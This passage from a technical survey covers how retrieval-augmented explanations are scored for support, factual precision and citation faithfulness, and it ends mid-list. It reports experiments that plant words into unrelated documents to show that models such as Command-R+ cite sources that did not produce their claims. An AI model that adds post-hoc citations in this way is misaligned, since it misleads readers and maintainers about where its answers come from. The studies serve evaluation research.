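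The formula recovers an average, so it can't identify which of the verifier's verdicts on the bridge answer was wrong. The "true" share is the share that the human annotators would have accepted. If they are as lenient about vague passages as the annotators in the AIS study were, the corrected score will be too high.

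## Scoring whether the explanation is true

The false June date in the bridge answer does not lower any of the scores described so far, because passage 1 gives that date. A reader deciding whether to believe the explanation needs to check it against something other than the retrieved passages. Factual precision is the share of an explanation's claims that are true according to a reference source.

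### FActScore

The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split a generated text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information (claims, in the terms used here), and check each against a knowledge source. For a response $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$,

$$f(y) = \frac{\phi(\mathcal{C}, c_1) + \dots + \phi(\mathcal{C}, c_n)}{n},$$

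where $\phi$ is again 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers, so refusals don't lower it.

The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether $\mathcal{C}$ supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the information in $\mathcal{C}$ neither conflicts nor overlaps. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because these roughly meet the assumptions. They had three commercial systems write about 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to label the claims, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. These systems date from early 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Scores fell steeply for obscure people, from 80% to 16% in ChatGPT's case.

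PerplexityAI also gave citations, but its cited sentences were no more likely to be accurate than its uncited ones. It cited something in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

With a reliable encyclopedia article on the bridge as $\mathcal{C}$, the November date, the wind speed and the flutter claim pass, and the June date fails, so factual precision is 3 of 4. The retrieved passages also support 3 of the 4 claims, but the unsupported one is the flutter claim. Both scores are therefore 0.75, although only two of the four claims pass both checks.

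### Short answers and F1 at K

A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. If it answers only that the bridge collapsed in November 1940, its score goes from 0.75 to 1. Precision also doesn't measure how much a model tells the reader. In a larger automated comparison, Min and colleagues found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equally precise, although GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score.

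SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google Search and adds a measure of recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same measure. Let $S(y)$ be the number of supported claims in a response, $N(y)$ the number of unsupported ones, and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Then

$$P(y) = \frac{S(y)}{S(y)+N(y)}, \qquad R_K(y) = \min\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K(y) = \frac{2\,P(y)\,R_K(y)}{P(y)+R_K(y)},$$

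with $F_1@K = 0$ if no claim has support. Take $K = 6$. The full bridge answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, which gives 0.60. The one-claim answer has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/6, which gives 0.29.

$K$ substitutes for a full list of the claims that an ideal long answer should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that such a list is impossible to make in most cases. Song and colleagues set $K$ for each type of question to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they compare, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models make.

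The measure can also rank long answers with many errors above short, accurate ones. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with a precision of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.57 at $K = 7$, which fits a response with 6 supported claims out of 14. At the same $K$, a response with one true claim and no errors would get 0.25. That ranking may suit someone who wants a detailed biography, but it's a poor fit for an explanation people will act on.

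$F_1@K$ also doesn't account for which facts an answer contains. Min and colleagues describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that omits how she got back into the line of succession, without which she would not have become queen. Similarly, an explanation of the bridge's collapse could reach $K$ with facts about the bridge's length and cost but leave out the cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) tries to fix this by extracting reference facts from documents retrieved for the question and measuring how many of those facts the response covers. Recall then depends on another round of retrieval, so if those documents don't mention flutter, omitting it doesn't lower an answer's recall.

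### A support score with a larger corpus

FActScore has the same form as the support scores in the previous section, with $\mathcal{C}$ in place of the retrieved passages. *Listen to the Context* (2025), which evaluates RAG on climate questions, calculates both scores with the same procedure and mainly changes the source of the evidence. Min and colleagues say explicitly that FActScore measures whether a source that users trust supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense.

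The automated version is itself a retrieval system that fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the claim is true. With ChatGPT as the verifier, InstructGPT's biographies scored 82.1% without the passages and 47.6% with them. The second score is much closer to the 42.5% from human annotators.

The score for a fixed answer therefore changes with the reference. The table applies four hypothetical reference sources to the bridge answer.

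| Reference source | Claims that fail | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate article | June | 3/4 |
| Accurate article that omits the wind speed | June, wind speed | 2/4 |
| Old physics textbook that gives resonance as the cause | June, flutter | 2/4 |
| Article that repeats the June error | None | 4/4 |

Gaps in the reference are probably the most common problem of the three. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with Google Search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. For another 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and for the remaining 2.2%, the results conflicted with each other. VERISCORE counts everything outside the 55% as unsupported, so a precision of 0.55 would be a bad estimate of how many claims are true.

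A source's omission of a fact can be evidence against a claim. Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues examined, 7 failed because the relevant Wikipedia page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if true, such as an actor's role in a well-known film. This reasoning is weaker for people with short pages, which may partly explain the low scores on obscure people. In one of the 30 cases, Wikipedia was inconsistent and partly wrong.

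A scorer that relies on outdated sources rejects new facts and accepts old ones that no longer hold. The problem is harder to notice if the retriever and the scorer use the same corpus. Any claim that the passages support then has support in the reference too, so with a perfect verifier, factual precision can't be lower than the support score. If that shared corpus contained the June error, the June date would pass both checks. *Listen to the Context* is vulnerable to this problem because it assumes that its knowledge base contains the relevant world knowledge. Detecting such errors requires a reference independent of the retriever's corpus.

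Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their models read passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A version of GPT-4o with access to the current web then labelled the claims in the models' answers for support and truth. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. People therefore reviewed every claim labelled "false" or "unverifiable", which raised the accuracy of the labels for one model's answers from 78% to 91%.

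### The four combinations of support and truth

Since support and truth can come apart, each claim falls into one of four groups. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, built a set of metrics that measures all four. They tested eight systems, pairing two retrievers with four language models, on 4,162 questions from ten domains. The last column of the table gives the results for their best system, GPT-4 with a retriever called E5-Mistral. The bridge answer has no claim that is both unsupported and false, so the table adds one. (Nobody died in the collapse, apart from a dog.)

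| Combination | Bridge example | Likely fault | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | November collapse, wind speed | None that these checks can find | 60.6% |
| Supported and false | June opening | The passage is wrong, or the model misapplied it | 32.4% |
| Unsupported and true | Flutter | The retriever missed the evidence, or the corpus lacks it | 1.4% |
| Unsupported and false | "The collapse killed six people" | The model made the claim up or misremembered it | 5.7% |

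These groups help a developer decide what to fix. If the June date came from a bad page, a different language model might repeat it, so the remedy is to correct the page or retrieve a better one. For the flutter claim, the developer can search the corpus for an article on flutter. If there is one, the retriever failed to find it. Ru and colleagues measure such failures with "claim recall", the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the retrieved passages. Claim recall was 83.5% for E5-Mistral and 74.0% for the keyword formula BM25.

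Many of the "false" claims in the 32.4% are probably true details that the reference answer left out, because Ru and colleagues count a claim as correct only if the reference answer for the question entails it. If the reference answer explained the flutter but gave no wind speed, the correct wind speed would count as an error. Most of the claims in this group (28.9 of the 32.4 points) came from passages that also contained something useful. Ru and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on a relevant passage as a whole.

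The figures also show how much support reveals about truth. The probability that a claim is true splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{supp.})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{supp.}) + P(\text{unsupp.})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsupp.}).$$

In this system, about 65% of supported claims were correct according to the reference answer, compared with about 20% of unsupported ones. Support is useful evidence that a claim is true, but a high support score does not imply high factual precision. Across the eight systems, support ranged from 87.9% to 95.9%, while precision was lower, from 52.1% to 62.0%. With E5-Mistral as the retriever, GPT-4 had the highest precision of the four models but only the third-highest support.

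Better retrieval raised support much more than correctness. Replacing BM25 with E5-Mistral raised GPT-4's support score from 87.9% to 92.9%, but its precision only from 61.0% to 62.0%. GPT-4 made fewer unsupported claims, both correct and incorrect, and repeated more passage material that was missing from the reference answers. A developer who tracked only the support score might overestimate the benefit to users.

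If the retrieved passages contain enough errors, how well they support an answer may no longer indicate whether it is true. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as changed dates and places, and tested signals for detecting a small Llama model's wrong answers. Rejecting answers by their support score worked no better than rejecting them at random. The probability the model assigned to the same answer without the passages was a much better signal, presumably because the model assigned lower probability to the planted errors when it relied only on its weights.

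Standard tools often don't score whether an explanation is true. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (2026), Mehta, Ojo and Curry note that RAGAS and a similar framework, ARES, do not properly check whether answers are correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) covers more. It separately tests whether a model can stay within a supplied document, answer from knowledge stored in its weights, use a search tool and answer questions about images, then combines the results into one overall score. The separate scores are more useful for choosing a model to write retrieval-augmented explanations, because a model could do well overall through its stored knowledge and still stray from the documents it receives.

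### Citations in fact-checking explanations

Automated fact-checkers give a claim a verdict, such as "false", and often explain it by citing evidence. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) tested such explanations on 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset that pairs each claim with numbered evidence passages. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 received the claim, the correct verdict and a selection of the evidence, and wrote an explanation with citations. The explanations therefore justify a verdict that the models did not reach themselves.

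To score the citations, Xing and colleagues hid every marker for one passage and asked people to find the sentences that should cite it. If the chosen sentences are $X_{pred}$ and the ones that originally had the marker are $X_{cit}$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|X_{pred} \cap X_{cit}|}{|X_{pred}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|X_{pred} \cap X_{cit}|}{|X_{cit}|},$$

and F1 combines the two as before. Annotators saw the whole explanation, whereas an entailment model reads one sentence at a time.

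Five people judged each claim. GPT-4's explanations had the highest average F1, at 0.63 when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had selected it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 and 0.53, and LLaMA2 scored 0.49 in both cases. These averages cover one randomly chosen passage per claim. When Xing and colleagues had GPT-4 do the annotators' task for every passage, GPT-4's explanations scored higher with human-selected evidence (0.67) than with evidence GPT-4 had selected (0.60).

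They also calculated how many explanations were "fully attributed", using an F1 threshold of 0.6. GPT-4 did best, but only 31% of its explanations qualified with human-selected evidence, and only 9% with evidence it selected itself. The 31% depends heavily on the judge. It came from using GPT-4 as the judge, while GPT-3.5 gave 66% and Mistral gave 19%. GPT-4's figure deserves the most weight because its judgments agreed best with people's (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the entailment model TRUE).

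Recovering a hidden citation is an easier test than checking for full support. In the bridge answer, a reader could easily match passage 1 to the sentence about dates and passage 2 to the sentence about wind. Both sentences would get an F1 of 1, even though passage 2 doesn't support the flutter claim and the June date is false. Xing and colleagues state that their method does not assess factual correctness.

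### Four automatic metrics on PolitiFact claims

Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared support metrics with an outside standard of truth. He took 350 claims that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and removed their rating and explanation from the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B then labelled each claim true, half true or false and wrote a justification. He scored the justifications with four metrics:

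- G-Eval asks a language model to rate the explanation from 1 to 5. Marinov used Llama 3.1 8B for this too, so the model was grading its own text.
- UniEval uses a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, here about its consistency with the evidence.
- FactCC classifies each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the evidence.
- QAGS turns each sentence into a question, answers it from the evidence, and compares the answer with the sentence.

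The metrics hardly agreed with each other, with pairwise rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.09 (1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship). Their scores also did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The average G-Eval score was 4.88 for explanations of wrong verdicts and 4.75 for explanations of right ones. The UniEval averages were 0.78 and 0.72, and FactCC and QAGS showed almost no difference. Median scores, however, were higher for right verdicts on all four metrics. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a right verdict, but the data don't show that wrong verdicts get better scores.

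That alone would not count against a support metric, because an explanation can follow misleading evidence to a wrong verdict. A further test is more damaging because it changed the support itself. Marinov added up to three sentences to each explanation. When the sentences were true but off topic, FactCC and UniEval scores dropped clearly, with UniEval's average falling from 0.75 to 0.44. When they were on topic but unsupported by the evidence, UniEval's average rose slightly, to 0.78. These metrics apparently detected a change of subject more readily than a lack of evidence. They would probably miss an addition like the flutter claim, which is on topic but absent from the passages.

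The setup explains some of the poor results. The original G-Eval used GPT-4, a much stronger judge than the one Marinov used. For UniEval, he split long evidence into pieces and averaged the explanation's score over all of them, which penalises an explanation whose support is in a single piece. QAGS compared whole sentences with short extracted answers, and its average stayed near 0.24 whatever he added. The thesis is therefore better evidence about these small, adapted versions than about the metrics at their best.

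Marinov also tried 150 claims from HoVer, a dataset whose claims require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Adding one word to one of these claims could lead Llama to the wrong verdict even when its explanation stayed the same and kept its high scores.

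## Why support and truth do not identify the model's mechanism

When an added word misled the model in Marinov's HoVer test, the scores could not show how the model had reached its verdict. The same is true of every support score and every measure of factual precision, however good its verifier is.

### Two models that write the same text

Suppose two models receive the question about the bridge and the same two passages. One takes the November date from passage 1, while the other retrieves the date from its weights and then selects a passage that agrees. Both output "The bridge collapsed in November 1940 [1]".

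Let $y$ be the text, including its citation, $A$ the passages and $W$ the facts about the world, or whatever reference source stands in for them. A support score or a factual precision score is some function $g$ of these three, and all three are the same for both models, so

$$g(y_{\text{read}}, A, W) = g(y_{\text{recall}}, A, W).$$

As a report of where the date came from, the citation is correct for the model that read the date in the passage but incorrect for the model that recalled it. Both models get the same score, so any rule that judges process-faithfulness from the score must be wrong about one of them. A better verifier can't avoid this error, and neither can a human expert who sees only the text, the passages and the facts.

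In statistical terms, the score does not identify the mechanism. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives an example from epidemiology, where a count of reported cases depends on how many people were infected and what share of infections doctors detected. A hundred reported cases could mean 200 infections with half detected, or 1,000 with a tenth detected. Collecting more counts of the same kind doesn't show which is right. Similarly, scoring another thousand answers does not distinguish two models that write the same thousand answers.

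Oh and Jin (2026) make a parallel argument about science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers often train a model to predict a phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin object that neither the check on the model's accuracy nor the check on the explanation takes the phenomenon's structure as an input, so even perfect results on both would not show how the phenomenon works. Support and truth scores likewise do not take the model's computation as an input, so even perfect scores would not show how the model produced its answer.

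*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) sorted claims from six small models by whether they came from the passages or from memory, and tested whether an entailment model could tell the two groups apart. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, about what guessing would give. To sort the claims, however, the experiment replaced a value in the passages with a false one, so the claims from memory contradicted the text, and a good entailment model would have caught many of them. The result therefore mostly shows that this one was poor at noticing altered dates and numbers, even though it appears to confirm the argument that support does not identify the mechanism. If the passages were unaltered and agreed with the model's memory, even a perfect entailment model would find the claims from memory supported.

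### Could identical text imply an identical process?

The argument assumes that the two models differ, which someone could deny by appealing to what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption, but they report it without defending it. It is clearly too strong for a single question, since the reading model would probably change its answer if passage 1 said October, and the recalling model would not. It is more plausible if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, including altered passages. But then the evidence has to include runs on other inputs, and a support score is calculated from one finished text.

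An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how forcing the values of a system's internal parts can help identify its mechanism. The system has an input $X$ of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Someone who only watches inputs and outputs can't tell whether the output depends on $A$, $B$ or both, because all three accounts predict the same outputs. If the input is 0 but $A$ is forced to 1, the output is 1, which rules out the account that uses only $B$. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead also gives an output of 1, which rules out the account that uses only $A$ and leaves the one that uses both.

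If $A$ is the passage and $B$ is the model's memory, the November date is an example of this situation when the model has it from both. Switching off one path while the other still works would show nothing, for the same reason that removing passage 1 might not change the answer. It would be more informative to activate one path without the other, for instance by using a passage that contains something the model could not have remembered.

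Researchers disagree about what such experiments can show. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests which look only at a model's outputs measure its self-consistency, and that measuring faithfulness requires examining its internal workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes these two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps.

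Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports on tiny networks trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of a network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part had several valid interpretations. Whether a date came from a passage or from memory is a much coarser question than which algorithm a network runs, so it may be easier to settle. Answering either question still requires evidence beyond the text, the passages and the facts.

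### Accurate reports of mistakes

An explanation can also be false, or lack support in the passages, and still correctly report how the model reached its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with correct argumentation for a task, because whether an argument is correct does not depend on how the model decided.

Support, truth and process-faithfulness can occur in any combination. The table gives an example of each combination, using the two bridge passages and supposing in each row that the model reached the claim in the way described. "[memory]" stands for the label that Wallat and colleagues would like models to use for claims from their weights.

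| How the model reached the claim | What it wrote | Supported? | True? | Process-faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read November in passage 1 | It collapsed in November [1] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled November | It collapsed in November [1] | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read June in passage 1 | It opened in June [1] | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misremembered the opening as June | It opened in June [1] | Yes | No | No |
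| Recalled flutter | Flutter destroyed it [memory] | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled flutter | Flutter destroyed it [2] | No | Yes | No |
| Mixed up the two dates in passage 1 | It opened in November [1] | No | No | Yes |
| Invented the deaths | Six people died [2] | No | No | No |

A developer trying to fix the model would learn more from the seventh row than from the second. The seventh row's claim that the bridge opened in November is wrong, but its citation leads to the passage the model misread. The second row has no visible error, but its citation would mislead anyone trying to change the model's answer by editing passage 1.

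Some evaluations therefore address these questions separately. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores whether the answer matches the expected one, whether the cited titles match the expected sources, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. It does not infer any of these results from another.

### Is support necessary for a faithful citation?

The misread citation in the seventh row fails the definition from Wallat and colleagues, which requires support as well as causal influence. Abbas and colleagues follow that definition, as does *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for sustainable finance. The citation passes under the wording in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), which builds on the same work but defines a faithful citation as one that occurs only when the model's internal computation used the document to construct the answer.

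The argument for including support in the definition of faithfulness is that readers expect it. Abbas and colleagues describe a citation as claiming both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. Someone who looks up passage 1 to confirm a November opening won't find it confirmed there, and a definition that called this citation faithful without qualification would be a poor guide for building a reliable product. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put more weight on origin and call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". The misread citation keeps that promise, since a reader who follows it finds the source of the sentence.

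The argument against the combined definition is that it gives two different failures the same label. It counts an explanation as unfaithful both when the model misreads a passage and when the model makes a claim from memory and adds a citation afterwards (post-rationalisation). A clearer passage might correct the misreading but might not affect the claim from memory. The support condition is also hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using correct answers to test faithfulness, because it compares what the model wrote with what a competent reader of the passage would have written.

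Much of this dispute is about what "faithfulness" means. The combined definition is a reasonable standard for a good citation, and the causal one is closer to what interpretability researchers mean by the word. The choice affects how to interpret a low support score. Under the combined definition, a citation that fails the support check is unfaithful, even though the failed check doesn't show whether the model used the passage.

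### When support is evidence of use

Support can still be evidence about the mechanism. Many models that answer from memory would write different text from a model that reads the passages, and in those cases support is some evidence that the model used them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often memory alone would produce a claim that the passage happens to support.

Let $U$ mean that the model used the passage for a claim, and $E$ that the passage supports the claim. Bayes' rule gives

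$$P(U \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(E \mid U)\,P(U) + P(E \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U)}.$$

Suppose that, before checking for support, someone thinks it equally likely that the model did or did not use the passage, so $P(U) = 0.5$. Suppose also that a model which uses the passage writes a supported claim 95% of the time. If memory would yield a supported claim just as often, then

$$P(U \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} = 0.5,$$

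and the check has changed nothing. If memory would do so only 2% of the time, the result is $0.475 / 0.485 \approx 0.98$. The table adds two cases in between, and shows what to conclude when the passage does not support the claim.

| Chance that memory yields a supported claim | Probability of use, claim supported | Probability of use, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
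| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The same sentence can contain claims from different rows. In the bridge answer, support for the November date is weak evidence that the model used the passage, since it could easily have learned the date elsewhere. The false June date is better evidence because few other texts would have taught it to the model. Mapmakers have used this principle to catch copiers by adding streets that do not exist.

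Models can often answer ordinary factual questions from memory. Abbas and colleagues asked a model with 7 billion parameters for 425 values without giving it any passages, and it produced 220 of them, or 52%. If 0.52 is the chance that memory yields a supported claim, support raises the probability that the model used the passages only from 0.5 to about 0.65. The true chance may be lower than 0.52, because they had selected values that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. Larger models probably remember more, which would make support weaker evidence that they used the passages.

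However, a model that knows a fact may still take it from the passage. When Abbas and colleagues changed the passages, the model followed the false version for 191 of the 220 values it could produce without them. A starting probability of 0.5 that the model used the passage is therefore too low for this model. Across the six models they tested, at most 15.7% of claims came from memory. If the starting probability is 0.9 and the model's memory always agrees with the passages, a successful support check leaves the probability at 0.9, so the confidence comes entirely from the experiment on the model.

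Support scores are better evidence that a model used a document when the document is private. If an unpublished inspection report says that engineers found 212 loose bolts, a model that writes "212" almost certainly read the report or a passage that repeats it. A generic claim from the same report, such as that the engineers recommended repairs, is much weaker evidence because a model could guess it.

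A model may answer correctly without using the retrieved document, even when the document is newer than its training data. A model trained before an election can't have learned the result, but it may predict it. Much of what a new document says was also already true when training ended, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

Researchers can invent documents containing facts that the model is very unlikely to have memorized. If the document supports what the model says about those facts, that is strong evidence that the model used the document. The model may still use real documents differently, because a familiar fact could come from either the document or memory.

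The chance that a model would produce a claim from memory is often unknown. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* sensibly suggests asking, in such cases, whether a proposed action would be justified across the whole range of values that the evidence allows. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.95, the probability that the model used the retrieved text, given a successful support check, could be anywhere from 0.98 down to 0.5. That might be enough for a developer deciding which answers to inspect first, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that a medical system relies on its guidelines.

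### What readers need from a citation

It would be unfair to fault support scores for not explaining how a model produced its answer, because their designers never intended them to. Rashkin and colleagues wanted to know whether a statement holds "according to" a source, and Worledge and colleagues say plainly that the methods behind such citations are not designed to explain model behaviour. A student who wants to confirm when the bridge collapsed can open the cited page and read the date, and the page's reliability does not depend on how the model arrived at that date.

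This defence works best when readers can judge the source. van Dort and Heuss worry about people who rely on a model because they lack the expertise to assess the documents, and who may trust an answer simply because it has citations. The mechanism also matters to anyone who maintains the system. A hospital that replaces an old dosage guideline needs the model to follow the new one. If the model had been recalling the old dose, nobody could have detected this from the support scores before the change.

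Whether information about sources helps people is a separate question from whether it is process-faithful, and Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested it in a user study published in January 2026. They prepared pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages with good coverage. The weaker one drew on partly relevant passages or came from the model's memory alone. Crowd workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with an explanation and judged it again. Each question used one of three types of explanation:

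- source attribution listed the supporting passages;
- factual grounding linked individual statements to passages;
- information coverage said whether the answer left out important aspects of the topic.

People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons they switched from the weaker answer to the better one, 27 times with factual grounding, 23 with source attribution and 19 with coverage. Even with explanations, people failed to pick the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some preferred answers that were clearer or gave more practical advice, and some said that sources didn't matter for subjective questions.

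The study had only 21 participants, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone first judged each pair without an explanation, so part of the change could come from judging it a second time.

When a weaker answer came from memory, the source explanation also said that it had "no traceable origin". Łajewska and Balog could say this because they had produced the answer that way themselves. A deployed system that searched for supporting passages after writing the same answer could have found some, and its users would have seen citations instead of the warning that the study's participants saw. Part of the benefit in this study may therefore have come from information about the answer's origin, which a support score does not provide.

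## Planting a claim in the wrong passage

A post-rationalised citation fits a claim that the model reached without using the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues suspected that a few shared words could be enough to produce this fit. To test this, they copied words from Command-R+'s answers into documents that it had not cited for those words, and checked whether the model then cited those documents for them.

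The test comes from Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation, which has two consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or get the same statement from somewhere else. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence. They thought testing the first would require knowing more about the model's internal decisions than current methods reveal.

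### The experiment on Command-R+

Command-R+ drafts its answer before adding citations, so it could place a citation marker just by comparing the draft's wording with that of the documents. The documents are already in the input when the model writes the draft, so adding markers afterwards doesn't by itself make them post-rationalisation. The model's documentation page, Cohere Labs' *c4ai command r plus*, describes a faster mode that writes the text and markers together, with some loss of accuracy.

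Wallat and colleagues used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia pages answer. The test had four steps:

1. Command-R+ answered a question from five retrieved documents and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short span that had a citation, typically about four tokens, and appended it to another document.
3. Command-R+ answered the question again with the altered document in its input.
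4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for the same span.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Command-R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two documents. The researchers then added the actor's name to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where it interrupted a sentence of Nixon's speech. They supplied this text as a sixth document. Command-R+ gave the same answer but cited the Nixon text along with the two original documents.

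They planted spans in three kinds of document: those retrieved by searches for unrelated questions, those Command-R+ had marked as relevant but not cited, and those it had cited for a different statement.

| Document that received the span | Cases | Span reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
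| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the new answer no longer contained the span, because the researchers then had no common statement whose citations they could compare. Dividing by all cases gives 9%, 39% and 35%. These figures show how much the rates depend on excluding those cases, but they aren't better estimates, because nobody knows what the model would have cited if it had repeated the span.

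### What the 57% measures

The published paper's abstract gives the result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", and the abstract of the earlier version by Wallat and colleagues has a similar phrase. The published conclusion is more accurate because it applies the 57% to the insertions. All 273 citations behind that figure point to documents that the researchers had altered to attract them, and no such documents are present when Command-R+ answers an ordinary question.

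In the *Rocky* example, the test counts the citation to the Nixon text as post-rationalised. It doesn't assess the other two citations, which could still be faithful. The share of Command-R+'s ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could therefore be higher or lower than 57%.

The high rate may also reflect how freely Command-R+ cites. It cited three of its five documents on average for a single statement, and a model that cites so many can easily add another that contains the same words. Adding one is a fault if the citation is supposed to identify the source of the claim, but a smaller fault than replacing the right source with a wrong one.

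### A control without planting

In Khan and Bhuyan's version of the test, the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a planted passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost it. They copied the four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence and added them to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence.

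When the researchers asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still in the input.

They also added a control. A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtracted the rate at which it cited the same passage without them:

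$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

For a retrieved but uncited passage, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same answer, which did not cite the passage for this claim. Khan and Bhuyan checked this on the 10,720 records where they had only appended words and found six exceptions, all from answers that repeated a sentence. The same reasoning would apply to the 57% for Command-R+ if it also gives the same answer to the same input.

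For a random passage, the control rate has to come from an experiment, because the researchers replace one of the retrieved passages as well as adding words, and an unfamiliar passage might attract citations on its own. Without any planted words, the replacement passage received a citation in 17 of 7,625 records (0.2%) across all the models they tested.

When the answer already cites the altered passage elsewhere, the result depends on what the scorer counts. Suppose a model cites passage 1 for the bridge's dates and passage 2 for the wind, and an experimenter plants "collapsed that November" in passage 2. A scorer that counts any citation of passage 2 in the answer will count the one in the sentence about the wind, even without the planted words. The experimenter chose passage 2 because the answer already cited it, so the control rate is 100%.

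On Natural Questions, all 69 answers cited such a passage before planting and 58 (84%) cited it afterward, so the attributable rate is −15.9 percentage points. Planting could only remove citations here, so the 84% does not measure how often it causes them. A stricter scorer counts the citation only if it belongs to the sentence that supplied the planted words. With that scorer, the attributable rate is 13.0 points, from 9 of 69 answers. The 55% for Command-R+ is not affected by a 100% starting rate, because Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the particular span.

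Khan and Bhuyan matched sentences between the two answers by their shared words and kept every case, whether or not the planted span reappeared. They had good reason to drop the filter for reappearance. Even with nothing planted, the same four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers because the model tended to write the same sentence again.

Their main measure was the rate for retrieved but uncited passages. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets:

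- On Natural Questions, the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims, an attributable rate of 14.0%.
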